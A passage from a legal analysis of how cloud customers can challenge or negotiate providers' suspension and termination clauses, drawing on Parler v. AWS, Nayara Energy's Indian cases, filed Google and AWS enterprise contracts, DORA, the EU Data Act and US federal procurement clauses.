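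A customer could instead ask a court to preserve its service until an arbitrator can act, and US federal courts have often accepted that they have this power. AWS might object that its agreement sends such requests to arbitration. The agreement's clauses for Brazil and Mexico expressly let courts grant interim measures before the arbitrators take office, but its US clause does not.

Google's US customers sue in courts in California. Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* change this for customers elsewhere. In much of Asia, the parties must try to settle for 30 days and, if they fail, go to arbitration in Santa Clara County, California. Meanwhile, either side may ask any competent court for an order protecting its rights. A suspended customer has reason to ask for one at once, since it might go out of business within the 30 days.

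Google's customers in most of Latin America must also arbitrate, but they are in a much worse position because the arbitrator "may not award non-monetary relief". If a company in Chile proves that Google wrongly suspended it, the arbitrator can't order Google to restore its service, and the agreement excludes liability for its lost revenue. The company could ask a local court for help, though the Latin American clause, unlike the Asian one, doesn't expressly allow this.

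### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler, a social network founded in 2018, asked the US District Court for the Western District of Washington to restore its AWS service. According to the court's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Parler had been an AWS customer since June 2018 and claimed 15 million user accounts. AWS said that it had repeatedly warned Parler about posts that encouraged violence and that Parler hadn't dealt with them properly. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. It blamed a surge of new users and said AWS had given the impression of wanting to expand their relationship.

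On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. On Saturday, January 9, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS wrote that Parler had no "effective process to comply" with its terms and posed a risk to public safety. Parler went offline during the night of January 10.

Parler sued the next morning and asked for an immediate order without a response from AWS. It hadn't certified that its lawyers had tried to notify AWS, as federal rules require, so the judge, Barbara Rothstein, made it give notice first. AWS replied on January 12, and the judge held a video hearing on January 14. She refused the order on January 21, ten days after Parler applied. At the loss rate in the worked example, a ten-day wait would have cost the example customer $25 million, even if it had then won the order.

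#### The argument over 30 days

Parler's main contract argument was that AWS had to give it 30 days to cure any material breach before terminating the agreement. It relied on section 7.2(b)(i), which gave either party that period. AWS answered that it had suspended Parler, not terminated the agreement, and that Parler was the party in breach.

The judge didn't need to decide whether AWS had suspended or terminated, because the next clause, section 7.2(b)(ii), let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend if it determined that Parler was in breach. Parler didn't deny that posts on its site broke the acceptable use policy, and its motion didn't address section 7.2(b)(ii). The judge concluded that Parler was unlikely to win on the contract.

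Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to restrain competition, pointing to AWS's different treatment of the two companies. An AWS executive swore that AWS didn't yet host Twitter's main service and had never discussed Parler with Twitter, and Parler offered no evidence to the contrary. Parler's remaining claim, that AWS had improperly interfered with its business, failed largely because AWS seemed to have been exercising its rights under the contract.

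#### The test for an injunction

A preliminary injunction is a court order that applies until the full case is decided. The applicant must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of fairness favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Courts in the western US may also accept a weaker case on the merits if it raises serious questions and the applicant would suffer far more hardship than the other side. The applicant must still meet the irreparable harm and public interest requirements.

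Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction". The judge accepted that this kind of harm could be irreparable, but made no finding on whether it was likely. She noted that Parler had weakened its argument by admitting that damages could compensate for much of the harm. That admission was a serious mistake for a customer to make. A standard agreement excludes damages for lost revenue, and a customer can argue that it needs an injunction for that reason, although courts differ on whether a party can rely on a limit it agreed to.

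The judge cited fairness and the public interest in refusing to make AWS host violent posts so soon after the attack on the Capitol. A customer with less inflammatory content would do better on both points. It could also ask for a narrower order giving it only read access to its data, which the provider would have less reason to oppose because it would not have to keep publishing anything.

The judge had ruled only on the interim order. Parler could have continued with its claims, but it dropped the federal case in March 2021 and filed a new one in a Washington state court. No published ruling appears to have decided whether AWS broke the contract. The order is good evidence of how hard it is to get service back quickly, but not a final decision on what AWS's clauses mean.

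#### Parler's case under the current clauses

AWS has since narrowed its power to terminate. Under the 2021 clauses, it could terminate immediately on any ground that justified suspension. Under the June 2026 agreement, it can do so only if the problem cannot be fixed or remains unresolved after 30 days of suspension. AWS can also now suspend for a breach only if the breach is material, whereas the clause the judge quoted covered any breach.

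These changes would probably not have kept Parler online. AWS could still have suspended it immediately for a material breach or because the posts could have exposed someone to liability. But Parler told the court that it was developing a better moderation system, so it could have argued that the problem was curable and AWS couldn't terminate yet. The distinction between suspension and termination made no difference in 2021, but it would matter a good deal now.

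Parler could also have relied on the two business days' notice for prohibited content in the current Service Terms. AWS gave it less than two days' notice, over a weekend. AWS would have replied that the case was urgent, and after January 6 it would probably have won that argument.

### Nayara Energy's cases against Microsoft and SAP

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, got its service back from Microsoft much faster. The EU imposed sanctions on its refinery on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft then cut off the company's services. According to S&P Global, Nayara lost access to its own data and tools. It also lost its email and the messaging program Teams, although it had paid for the services.

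Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's objection that Microsoft had acted solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions. On July 28 the court issued notice to Microsoft, requiring it to respond. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that Microsoft restored full access two days later, before the hearing.

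Accounts of how the case ended differ slightly. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the company withdrew its petition. The Free Press Journal reports that the court disposed of it in Nayara's favour, allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred and told Microsoft to address any further concerns. Either way, the court didn't decide whether Microsoft had broken the contract or whether the EU sanctions justified the suspension. The case suggests that filing quickly can bring a provider back to negotiations, but Nayara supplies about 7 per cent of India's petrol stations, and an ordinary customer would have less influence.

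Nayara's dispute with the software company SAP did produce a ruling. SAP India blocked Nayara's access to technical support in July 2025, according to Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026). In September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered SAP India to restore the services immediately. The court's finding of a breach of contract was "prima facie", or provisional, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026). Jha's *EU sanctions cannot override contracts* reports that the court considered the abrupt suspension illegal. In November, Amar Ujala's Hindi article *रूसी कंपनी से संबंध पर प्रतिबंध* (2026) reported an order for the support to continue.

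This is the most encouraging recent decision for customers, but the order took about 14 months, and few companies could wait that long for their main computing systems. The case also concerned software support from an Indian company, not rented servers, and its reasoning may not apply to contracts that expressly address sanctions. In section 11.6 of AWS's agreement, the customer promises that it is not on any sanctions list, including the EU's. If Nayara had signed that agreement, AWS could have argued that Nayara was in breach even if EU law didn't apply in India. The trade-law clause in the Microsoft Customer Agreement would support a similar argument by Microsoft.

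Indian customers of AWS must arbitrate in New Delhi, and the courts there hear any related applications. Google's Indian customers can sue directly in the New Delhi courts. Customers of either company could therefore cite the SAP order to a court that is likely to take it seriously.

### Challenges based on good faith or unfair terms

California and Washington law include a duty of good faith in every contract. This duty helps a customer most where the provider has to exercise judgement. If AWS "reasonably determines" that an account is a security risk after ignoring the customer's evidence, the customer can argue that the determination was neither reasonable nor in good faith. That argument is much harder to make against a clear right to terminate for any reason, like the one in the Google Apps case, because courts generally won't let the duty override the contract's express words.

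No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used good faith or unfair-terms law to strike down one of the four providers' suspension clauses. Legislation has had more effect on the contracts. Google Cloud's log records changes in November 2023 to five sections, on matters such as billing, payment disputes and late payment, to comply with Australian law on unfair contract terms. The log lists no change for that reason to the main suspension clause, the termination clauses or the liability cap. Australia's law mainly protects consumers and small businesses, so it wouldn't help a company that spends $60 million a year.

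The EU Data Act could help a larger customer. Article 13 protects businesses of any size from unfair terms that another business imposes on them, if the terms concern access to data or liability and remedies for data-related obligations. A business can't enforce such a term if it excludes liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence. The Act also presumes that a term is unfair if it prevents the customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable period after termination.

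An EU customer that AWS terminates for cause could use this rule to claim time to retrieve its data. AWS could respond that its agreement doesn't promise retrieval but doesn't forbid it either. That response is weak if the customer can no longer log in. Under the same article, a right to terminate at unreasonably short notice is presumed unfair unless there are serious grounds. Whether the notice is too short depends partly on how easily the customer could move. A customer with 50 petabytes could argue that 30 days is too short, though a provider would dispute that its termination clause concerns data at all.

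Article 13 applies to contracts made after September 12, 2025, and will apply to older open-ended contracts, such as AWS's, from September 12, 2027. It protects customers only against terms they tried to negotiate and couldn't influence. A customer that expects a refusal should therefore still ask for the change in writing and keep the provider's answer.

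## Negotiating the clauses in an enterprise contract

A customer that commits to spend tens of millions of dollars a year can often negotiate an agreement to replace the standard one. Most of these agreements are confidential, but US-listed companies sometimes have to file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they describe others in their annual reports. The filings show that Google has given up termination for convenience, narrowed its power to suspend and promised departing customers another year of service. There is less evidence about AWS, and none of the filings discussed here involves Microsoft or Oracle.

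### What the filings can prove

Two Google contracts are the most useful because most of their text is public. Snap, which runs Snapchat, signed Google's *Order Form*, with a full licence agreement attached, on January 30, 2017, and promised to spend at least $400 million a year for five years. Google signed its master agreement with the blockchain company Block.one on September 4, 2020. For AWS, the best evidence is a summary in the annual report of one customer, the ride-hailing company Lyft (2026).

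Snap's filing omits many of the most useful numbers, including the cure period for a breach and the notice Google must give before suspending for non-payment. It also omits whole sentences, so a clause that looks generous may have an exception that outsiders can't see. Block.one's filing mainly omits sums of money and an interest rate, but its suspension and termination clauses are complete.

Public announcements are much less helpful. Amazon announced that Pinterest planned to commit $4 billion to AWS through 2031, and Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented AWS, describes the chips Pinterest will use. Neither explains how the contract can end. CRN's *Slack Technologies S-1 Reveals $250 Million AWS Cloud Deal* gives Slack's minimum spending, $50 million a year, but no termination terms. Commitments this large show that the customers had bargaining power, but they don't show how the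 customers used it.

The older contracts also show only what a provider once accepted. A customer can cite them as precedents, but Google may have changed its policy since.

### Termination for convenience

In 2017, as now, AWS's standard agreement let it terminate for any reason on 30 days' notice. Lyft had better terms by 2019. It had promised AWS at least $300 million between January 2019 and December 2021, and according to CIO Dive, AWS could terminate for convenience only after March 31, 2022, three months after that commitment ended. Lyft's minimum was $80 million a year, not far above the example customer's $60 million, so its contract is a more realistic precedent than Snap's.

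Lyft's current agreement with AWS runs until December 2030. The only termination right that Lyft describes is for a material breach, after written notice and 30 days to cure. Lyft describes it in a warning to investors about relying on AWS, where it would have had good reason to mention that AWS could end the agreement on short notice, so AWS has probably given up termination for convenience again. But the summary doesn't mention suspension, government requests or the loss of a technology partner, and AWS may have kept its powers in those cases.

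The readable part of Snap's contract with Google gives neither side a right to terminate for convenience. After the first five years, the contract renews for a year at a time unless one side gives notice. Google and Snap omitted the end of the clause on termination for breach. The missing text could contain another right to terminate, though that would be an odd place for one.

Block.one got even better terms. Under section 12.2 of its agreement, Google cannot terminate for convenience, but Block.one can do so on 30 days' notice, subject to any spending it has promised.

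Google can end that contract without a breach in one case. If someone acquires more than half of Block.one, Block.one must tell Google within 30 days, and Google then has 30 days in which it may terminate with immediate effect. Snap's contract has a similar notice requirement, but the filing omits the consequences. A start-up that hopes to be bought should take this clause as seriously as termination for convenience, because the buyer may be one of the provider's competitors.

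### Suspension

Snap's contract requires several steps before Google may suspend over an ordinary AUP violation. Once Snap actually knows of a violation, it must make reasonable efforts to remove the offending data or block the offending user. If it doesn't, Google may notify Snap of the specific violation and ask it to act. Google may suspend only if Snap fails to comply by a deadline that the filing omits. If Google discovers a violation by reviewing Snap's data or applications, it must describe the violation in reasonable detail and allow a reasonable time to cure it.

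Google can act faster in an emergency, but the definition of an emergency is narrow. Either an AUP violation "disrupts or will disrupt" the services, other customers' use of them or Google's network, or an outsider has gained unauthorised access. Google must limit the suspension to the minimum extent and duration. Under the AWS standard agreement of the time, a use that "could" harm AWS's systems was enough for suspension.

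Under Block.one's agreement, Google may suspend for an AUP violation only after describing the violation and waiting 72 hours, or longer if Block.one shows it is taking reasonable steps to fix the problem. A notice sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday therefore gives Block.one until at least Monday evening, compared with Saturday evening under Google's standard terms. Every suspension must be as limited and as short as its cause allows.

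Google may suspend Block.one for non-payment only when a bill is more than 14 days overdue, and must give seven days' warning. Bills are due after 30 days, so the earliest Google can suspend is 45 days after the invoice. But under an addendum, most of these payment terms don't apply when a customer buys through a reseller, as Block.one apparently did. The addendum also lets Google suspend a customer that loses its link to a billing account and doesn't restore it after notice. A customer that buys through a reseller has to negotiate with both companies, because the reseller's contract may reintroduce the risks that the provider's contract removed.

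Snap also has a better claim to compensation than a customer on Google's standard terms. Its contract excludes lost revenue unless the loss results from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer with this exception might recover its lost profit after a grossly negligent suspension. Block.one's exceptions don't include gross negligence, so even a customer with strong suspension terms may have a weak claim when the provider ignores them.

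### The powers providers keep

Neither contract stops Google from suspending service over a security threat or an unpaid bill. Google has good reasons for keeping both rights. Its customers share networks and machines, so an intruder in one account can threaten the others. A large customer that has stopped paying can also run up debt quickly, at about $1.15 million a week in the example customer's case.

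A provider also won't promise to keep providing a service when doing so would break the law. Block.one's agreement lets Google suspend when "necessary to comply with law". The readable suspension clauses in Snap's contract don't include this ground, but the contract excuses Google from performing when "extraordinary acts of government" prevent it.

A customer can still negotiate how sure the provider must be before it acts. "Necessary to comply with law" is a stricter test than the reasonable belief required by Google's current standard terms, because under the stricter test Google would be in breach if it misread the law. An AWS customer should ask the company to replace "requests of governmental entities" with "binding orders". AWS already uses similar wording in its promise about disclosing customers' data, so it would have difficulty arguing that the phrase is unworkable.

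### What regulated customers gain

Regulators require banks and insurers to have certain contract terms, and a provider that refuses those terms loses the business. Banks and insurers can therefore obtain terms that other customers of the same size may not.

In the European Union, the main rules are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025. DORA places the duty on the financial company, which may not sign a technology contract that lacks the required terms. Under Article 28, it must be able to terminate in four situations:

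- The provider has significantly breached the law or the contract.
- The company's monitoring has revealed circumstances that could affect the provider's performance.
- The provider has shown weaknesses in managing technology risk, particularly in protecting data.
- The regulator can no longer supervise the company effectively because of the contract.

If the service supports a "critical or important" function, such as a bank's payment system, the company also needs an exit strategy. It has to identify alternatives, write a transition plan and test it sufficiently. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients.

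Article 30 of DORA requires every contract to include termination rights with minimum notice periods and to ensure that the company can recover its data in an easily accessible format after termination or if the provider fails. For critical or important functions, the contract must also provide a "mandatory adequate transition period" in which the provider continues the service while the company moves. DORA doesn't set a length for this period but requires it to suit the complexity of the service, so 30 days would be hard to defend for a bank's main systems.

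AWS's standard agreement has a gap under these rules because it guarantees no period for retrieving data after a termination for cause. DORA makes no exception for that case, so a bank that signed only the standard agreement would have trouble complying.

DORA puts few limits on a provider's power to terminate for convenience or suspend service. It doesn't forbid termination for convenience, though the transition period reduces the damage. A bank can argue that this period must apply whichever party ends the contract, since Article 30 makes no distinction, but a provider would resist serving a bank that has stopped paying. Articles 28 and 30 set no specific limit on suspension, so a bank with an excellent exit clause could still lose its service immediately and has to negotiate the suspension clause separately.

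All four providers offer financial customers an addendum or amendment meant to supply the terms regulators require. Block.one's contract with Google predates DORA, but it illustrates such terms. Google agreed to allow audits by the customer and its financial regulator, and to negotiate in good faith over changes the customer needs for regulatory reasons. In return, Google may charge for "exceptionally burdensome" requests, and the customer must keep what it learns confidential.

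Google also promised not to suspend or terminate because of a "resolution", the process by which regulators take control of a failing bank to keep its essential services running. The contract's definition also covers a business that is likely to fail. The promise depends on the customer continuing to pay, which a failing company may be unable to do. AWS's standard agreement, by contrast, lets AWS suspend a customer for insolvency alone.

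Section 11.2 of the same contract's services schedule could help any suspended customer, because it provides that the customer "will at all times have access to Customer Data" through the standard functions of the services. Google could respond that this sentence appears in a section on helping regulators, or that a suspended service has no functions, which it could also argue under its data processing addendum. But the words "at all times" favour the customer, and headings do not affect the agreement's meaning. A customer that wants this protection should still ask for a sentence that expressly provides access during suspension.

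It is less clear whether a regulated customer can leave without paying the rest of its commitment. Block.one may terminate its contract with Google if the law requires it or a regulator directs it to. Block.one could argue that it would then owe nothing more, because this right, unlike its right to terminate for convenience, isn't expressly "subject to any financial commitments". Google could reply that the parties released the commitment expressly when they meant to, since Block.one may leave over an unacceptable new subcontractor "notwithstanding any financial commitment". Both arguments are reasonable, and a bank could avoid the dispute by using that last phrase in the regulatory termination clause too.

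An unregulated customer can ask for these terms too. The provider has already written the clauses and worked out how to comply with them, so it can't easily claim that a transition period or a longer cure period is impractical. It can still refuse, because no regulator is forcing it to agree.

### What to ask for, in order of value

The best time to negotiate is before signing or renewing a spending commitment, ideally with another provider bidding. Fortune (2017) reported that Snap amended its AWS agreement on February 8, 2017, nine days after signing with Google, and promised AWS $1 billion by December 2021. So Snap was dealing with both companies at about the same time. A customer that raises these points a year into a three-year commitment has much less to offer.

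The filed contracts show the final terms, but not what the customer first requested or how the provider objected. The last column of the table therefore gives terms that a provider has accepted, while the other columns suggest an approach based on those terms and each side's interests. Advisers may have seen many confidential contracts, but they also sell help negotiating them. If an adviser calls a term "standard", the customer should ask to see a signed example with the names removed.

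| Aim | First request | Fallback | Likely objection | Filed precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar termination for convenience | None until the commitment ends | 12 months' notice | The provider wants to be able to drop a customer that becomes a burden | Snap and Block.one; Lyft, from summaries |
| Limit suspension | Only the resource causing the problem, for as long as it lasts | The smallest part the provider can reasonably isolate | It may be unclear during an attack which resource is responsible | Snap; Block.one |
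| Require notice and escalation | 72 hours to cure, a call to a named contact, and a senior executive's approval before a full suspension | In emergencies, notice and reasons immediately afterwards | Harm spreads during the delay | 72 hours for Block.one; urgent notices for Snap |
| Secure retrieval | 90 days of read access after any termination | 60 days, with fees paid in advance | The data may be illegal, or the customer may not pay | No separate right; both contracts provide transition service |
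| Secure transition service | 12 months at current prices, whoever terminates | Six months, paid monthly in advance | The provider doesn't want to keep serving a customer that broke the rules | 12 months for Snap and Block.one |
| Freeze the AUP | The version at signing applies for the whole term | No new ban on the customer's existing uses without six months' notice | One policy has to cover everyone and keep up with new abuses | A partial limit for Block.one |
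| Release committed spend | The commitment falls for each day of suspension and ends if the provider terminates | An automatic reduction after 30 days | A customer could provoke a suspension to escape its commitment | Partial release for Snap and Block.one |

The customer also has to make sure that the concessions it wins prevail over the standard documents. In its 2017 standard agreement, AWS refused to be bound by different terms in a customer's order or in a response to a request for proposals. A salesperson's emailed assurance is unlikely to help either. The signed agreement should rank above the service terms and the AUP, and should require both sides' signatures for any amendment. Otherwise, the AWS Service Terms, which normally rank first, could override a longer cure period that the customer had negotiated.

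#### Termination and suspension

A customer should first negotiate the provider's right to terminate for convenience, because that right can undo the other protections. The customer should ask to remove it in terms that also cover termination after a change of control. If the provider won't agree, the customer could limit the change-of-control right to cases where one of a few named competitors buys the customer. The customer also needs a long notice period for non-renewal. Twelve months is a reasonable request, since the example customer would need 66 days just to copy its data over one line and much longer to rebuild its systems.

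An AWS customer can use the provider's own standard terms to argue for a narrower suspension clause. Under section 1.4 of the Service Terms, if a customer leaves prohibited content in place after notice, AWS may suspend services only to the extent that it can't remove or block the content itself. The customer can ask AWS to apply the same principle to every ground for suspension, so that AWS fixes the specific problem if possible and suspends more only if that doesn't work. The provider's point about uncertainty during an attack is fair, so the customer could accept a wider suspension for the first few hours if the provider then has to restore everything it has found to be unaffected.

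#### Notice and escalation

Snap negotiated better notice terms than usual. Google must mark a suspension notice as urgent and send a second copy to the project's owner. It must also deliver paper notices of breach or termination to Snap's legal department by hand, courier or certified mail. Block.one accepted the usual rule that any notice can be sent by email, so a 72-hour cure period could pass while the only notice sat in a spam folder.

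Neither filed contract has a readable clause requiring a telephone call or an executive's approval before a suspension. A provider may not want these requirements in the contract because failing to call would then be a breach. If so, the customer can ask instead for a written operating procedure that lists contact names and telephone numbers for both sides. The procedure would be harder to enforce, but most wrongful suspensions probably come from mistakes, which a call to the right person can correct faster than a lawsuit.

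#### Retrieval and transition

A customer that obtains a transition period, which keeps its systems running, should also ask for a separate retrieval period, so that it can still read and copy its data if it loses the use of its machines. Google keeps its suspension powers during the transition periods of Snap and Block.one, and it may also suspend Snap's transition service until Snap pays any undisputed bills.

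The two transition clauses also have weaknesses that a later customer could correct. Snap's 12-month transition period is "subject to" a subsection that the filing omits. That subsection might exclude termination for Snap's own breach, so the contract doesn't prove that Google would keep serving a customer it had terminated for cause.

Block.one's clause has no such exclusion, but its deadline is poorly worded. Block.one must ask for the transition "before thirty (30) days' of the relevant termination or expiration date". If this means at least 30 days before termination, a customer that received notice of a breach on March 1, with termination due on March 31, would have to ask on March 1. A customer terminated immediately for a change of control could never ask in time. An arbitrator or judge might choose a reading that favors the customer, but a customer can prevent the problem by negotiating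 the right to ask at any time up to 30 days after receiving notice of termination.

The parties also need to agree on the transition price in advance. Snap's discounts appear in a pricing exhibit that applies only "during the Initial Term", so the readable text doesn't guarantee them during the transition. If the example customer's $60 million a year reflects a 20 per cent discount, the same services would cost $75 million a year at list prices.

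EU customers have separate switching rights under the Data Act, but a contractual transition period is still worth having because it can cover termination by the provider.

#### Changes to the acceptable use policy

Even with a $2 billion commitment, Snap doesn't appear to have negotiated a fixed version of Google's acceptable use policy. Its contract refers to the policy as it stood at signing "and as the same may be amended from time to time". Google could make commercially reasonable changes that applied to all its customers, subject to a sentence that the filing omits.

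Block.one's contract forbids changes that have "a material adverse impact on Customer's rights" under Google's online terms, unless the law or a material security risk requires them. This may not protect the customer against new bans, because an AUP consists mostly of prohibitions and Google could argue that adding one doesn't reduce any right the customer had under it. The customer could answer that it had a right to do whatever the policy didn't forbid. It would be safer to describe the business and its use of the service in the order form, and have the provider agree that this use complies with the AUP. Google's order form ranks above its online terms, so a later change to the policy wouldn't override that description.

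#### Committed spend

Lyft has committed to spend at least $562.5 million with AWS from January 2026 to December 2030, including at least $100 million each year. Lyft warns that it may have to pay the difference if it spends less, and *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its accounts, describes the arrangement as "noncancellable". Unless the contract provides otherwise, a customer with such terms could lose access for months and still have to pay the shortfall.

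Under the readable terms of its contract with Google, Snap owes no further minimum payments if it terminates because of Google's uncured material breach. If the contract ends early for another reason, Google may bill Snap for the shortfall against that year's minimum. For example, if Google terminated for Snap's breach three months into a year in which Snap had paid $100 million of a $400 million minimum, Google could bill the remaining $300 million. The readable text doesn't expressly let Google bill the minimums for later years, but Google might claim them as damages.

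Block.one's contract addresses suspension directly. If Google suspends certain "Key Services" for more than two months to comply with the law or protect its systems, it must refund unused prepaid fees, and the parties must "negotiate in good faith" to reduce the commitment. By then the example customer would have lost two months of use, which represent $10 million of its commitment, and Google would not have to agree to a reduction. The clause gives no relief after a suspension for an AUP violation.

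Google accepted a firmer duty elsewhere in the same contract. If it suspends services for more than two months because of an infringement claim, or if an event beyond its control affects them for that long, Google "will agree to amend" the commitment in proportion to the customer's spending on those services. A customer should ask for the same wording in the suspension clause. The provider may object that the customer could provoke a suspension on purpose. The customer can address this by excluding suspensions caused by its own material breach, provided that a court or arbitrator, not the provider alone, decides whether a breach occurred.

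## Limiting cutoff in government contracts

Government buyers limit a provider's power to suspend or terminate service partly by negotiating, as large companies do, and partly through procurement rules. Where a procurement rule applies, it changes the provider's standard agreement as a condition of the sale, so the agency doesn't have to persuade the provider to change its suspension clause.

### The US federal clause

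The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the US government and runs contracts from which other agencies can order. Its acquisition regulation, the GSAR, has a clause on commercial products and services, 552.212-4, one paragraph of which amends "commercial supplier agreements", meaning the terms a vendor customarily offers to the public. The definition includes online terms of service, so it covers the standard agreements of all four providers.

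The paragraph was numbered (w) in the January 2023 text, which GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) still showed in June. It became (v) in July 2026, when GSA rewrote much of its regulation under an executive order on simplifying procurement. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memorandum by GSA's senior procurement executive, allowed staff to use the new text at once and apparently required them to use it from October 19, 2026. For contracts already awarded, the contracting officer (the official responsible for the contract) decides whether to update the clause. Both numbers are therefore in use, and an agency in a dispute should cite the one in its own contract.

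The rewrite kept the protection against cutoff almost word for word. The supplier may not withdraw, end or suspend the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract permits it. If the supplier believes the agency is in breach, it must pursue a claim under the Contract Disputes Act or another federal statute and keep performing while it does so.

Under that Act, a supplier first submits its claim to the contracting officer. If the officer denies it, the supplier can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which may take years. If the example customer were a federal agency and AWS accused it of a material breach, the standard agreement would let AWS suspend the agency's services as soon as it sent an email, whereas the federal clause would require AWS to leave them running and argue about the breach afterwards.

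The words "except as allowed by this contract" are better read as not permitting AWS to suspend service under its own terms. AWS could argue that they do, because the clause treats the supplier's agreement as part of the government contract. But the paragraph defines "this agreement" as the supplier's terms and uses "this contract" for the government's, which suggests that the permission has to come from the government's document. AWS's reading would also leave the paragraph with almost no effect, since nearly every supplier's terms allow suspension. And when GSA finalised an earlier version of the clause in 2018, it added language to make clear that the clause prevails over the supplier's terms.

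AWS would have a stronger case in a security emergency. The duty to keep performing during a claim applies when the supplier believes the agency is in breach, but an agency whose account an intruder has taken over may not have breached anything. The general ban on unilateral suspension still applies, but a judge would probably hesitate to punish a provider for isolating a compromised machine for a few hours, particularly if the agency's own security rules required it.

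The same paragraph removes several other powers described earlier:

- The provider can't end the contract on 30 days' notice without a reason, unless the government's contract gives it that right.
- It can't require binding arbitration unless agency guidance specifically authorises it.
- It can't impose a material change to its terms without a modification that both sides sign. A change is material if it alters the government's rights or obligations, raises its prices or lowers the level of service.

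A new ground for suspension, such as the one Google added in September 2026 for customers who might not pay, would alter the government's rights. Google couldn't enforce it against an agency whose contract has this clause until the agency agreed to it.

A second GSA clause, 552.232-78, makes this last point less certain. It repeats the duty to keep performing, and GSA staff must include it in all contracts, including those for commercial services. But under its July 2026 version, a change to the government's rights is material only if it alters them "significantly". A provider whose contract contained both clauses might argue that a minor new restriction was not material under 552.232-78. The agency could answer that 552.232-78 refers to purchases under other parts of the federal rules, while 552.212-4 is the clause for commercial services.

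### Where federal agencies remain exposed

AWS's standard agreement takes the opposite approach to a conflict with federal rules. Section 11.12 requires anyone using the services for the government to stop immediately if the agreement's terms don't meet the government's needs or are inconsistent "in any respect" with federal law. In section 11.2, AWS also refuses to be bound by different terms in a customer's order. Read literally, these sections require an agency that has only the online agreement to stop using the services as soon as its lawyers find a conflict, which they would quickly do because the agreement requires arbitration.

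Which approach prevails depends on how the agency bought the service. If the agency ordered under a contract containing the GSA paragraph, that paragraph applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the supplier's agreement, including section 11.12. If an agency employee opened an account online, there may be no contract containing the paragraph.

Small purchases are the most likely to fall into this gap. Federal employees can buy goods and services worth up to about $15,000 with a government payment card, often without a written contract. Only one of GSA's clauses on supplier terms, 552.232-39, applies to these purchases automatically. It protects the government from being bound by promises to pay penalties or cover other people's losses, but it doesn't require the supplier to keep performing. An agency team that starts a trial on a payment card and comes to depend on the service therefore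 has little more protection from suspension than a private customer. The team should move the account to a full contract before using the service for anything important.

The GSA paragraph may not bind the provider when an agency buys through a reseller. It describes the supplier's agreement as part of a contract between "the commercial supplier and the U.S. Government", so if the reseller is the only company that signed, the provider can argue that it never accepted the duty to keep performing. The agency could claim against the reseller, but the reseller can't restore the service. An agency that buys this way should get the provider's written acceptance of the clause.

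An agency can also lose service because of its own budget. GSA lets agencies fund some fixed-price contracts for continuing services in instalments. Under clause 552.232-70, the contractor isn't authorised to work beyond the money allotted so far. If the agency doesn't allot more in time, the contracting officer must terminate the unfunded part.

The contractor must warn the agency an agreed number of days before the bill reaches 85 per cent of the allotted sum. Suppose an agency allots $60 million for a year, spends it evenly and has agreed on 30 days' notice. The bill would reach 85 per cent on about day 310, so the warning would be due on about day 280. The agency would then have 85 days of funding left. Copying 50 petabytes over one line takes 66 days, so the agency could finish in time if it started promptly. Termination costs count towards the limit and would bring both dates forward.

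Similarly, the ban on automatic renewal prevents a supplier from charging for another year that nobody approved, but it leaves an agency that forgets to renew with no right to the service after the term ends. The provider's duty to keep performing covers only rights the government already has, so the provider doesn't have to sell it new ones.

If a provider ignores the clause and suspends anyway, the text provides no fast way to restore service. The agency's leverage is mostly commercial. It can terminate the contract for the provider's default and claim its losses, and Koses includes procedures for excluding contractors from government work. Prolonged performance failures, or failures on more than one contract, may justify considering an exclusion. For a provider with billions of dollars in federal sales, exclusion is a greater threat than one agency's claim for damages.

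### The federal AI clause proposed in 2026

On March 6, 2026, GSA proposed a separate clause, 552.239-7001, for AI products sold through its main catalogue of contracts. According to *AI for Government* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the clause would take precedence over any other contract terms related to AI, including the seller's standard terms.

The draft would affect the grounds on which a provider can cut the government off, as well as the procedure. The contractor would grant an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", as quoted in *GSA's New AI Clause* by the law firm Baker Botts. The existing clause requires a supplier to keep performing while it argues that the agency broke the acceptable use policy. Under the draft, a lawful use could hardly be a breach, even if the policy prohibited it. Baker Botts interprets the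 draft clause as overriding vendors' safety policies.

An irrevocable licence doesn't by itself keep a cloud service running, because it only gives the agency permission to use the system, and someone must still operate the machines. A provider might accept that the agency still had its licence but claim that it had no duty to supply the computing. The agency would then need to rely on the older clause on continued performance.

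The draft could also make a contractor promise the government an irrevocable right that the contractor cannot guarantee. Baker Botts points out that a contractor may have only a non-negotiable click-through agreement with the company whose model it uses. That company could withdraw the right under its own terms. If it did, the contractor would be in breach and the agency would still have no model.

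The clause drew a lot of attention from contractors. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA then extended the comment period to April 3 and moved the proposal to a later update of the catalogue. The clause doesn't appear in GSA's rewritten regulation of July 2026, but GSA could add it directly to its catalogue contracts, so an AI supplier may want to check its latest contract modification for it.

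More renumbering is likely because GSA intends to replace its current interim text through formal rulemaking, with public comment. The government-wide rules that text builds on have already reached that stage for 20 of their parts, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

### Texas's contract with Oracle

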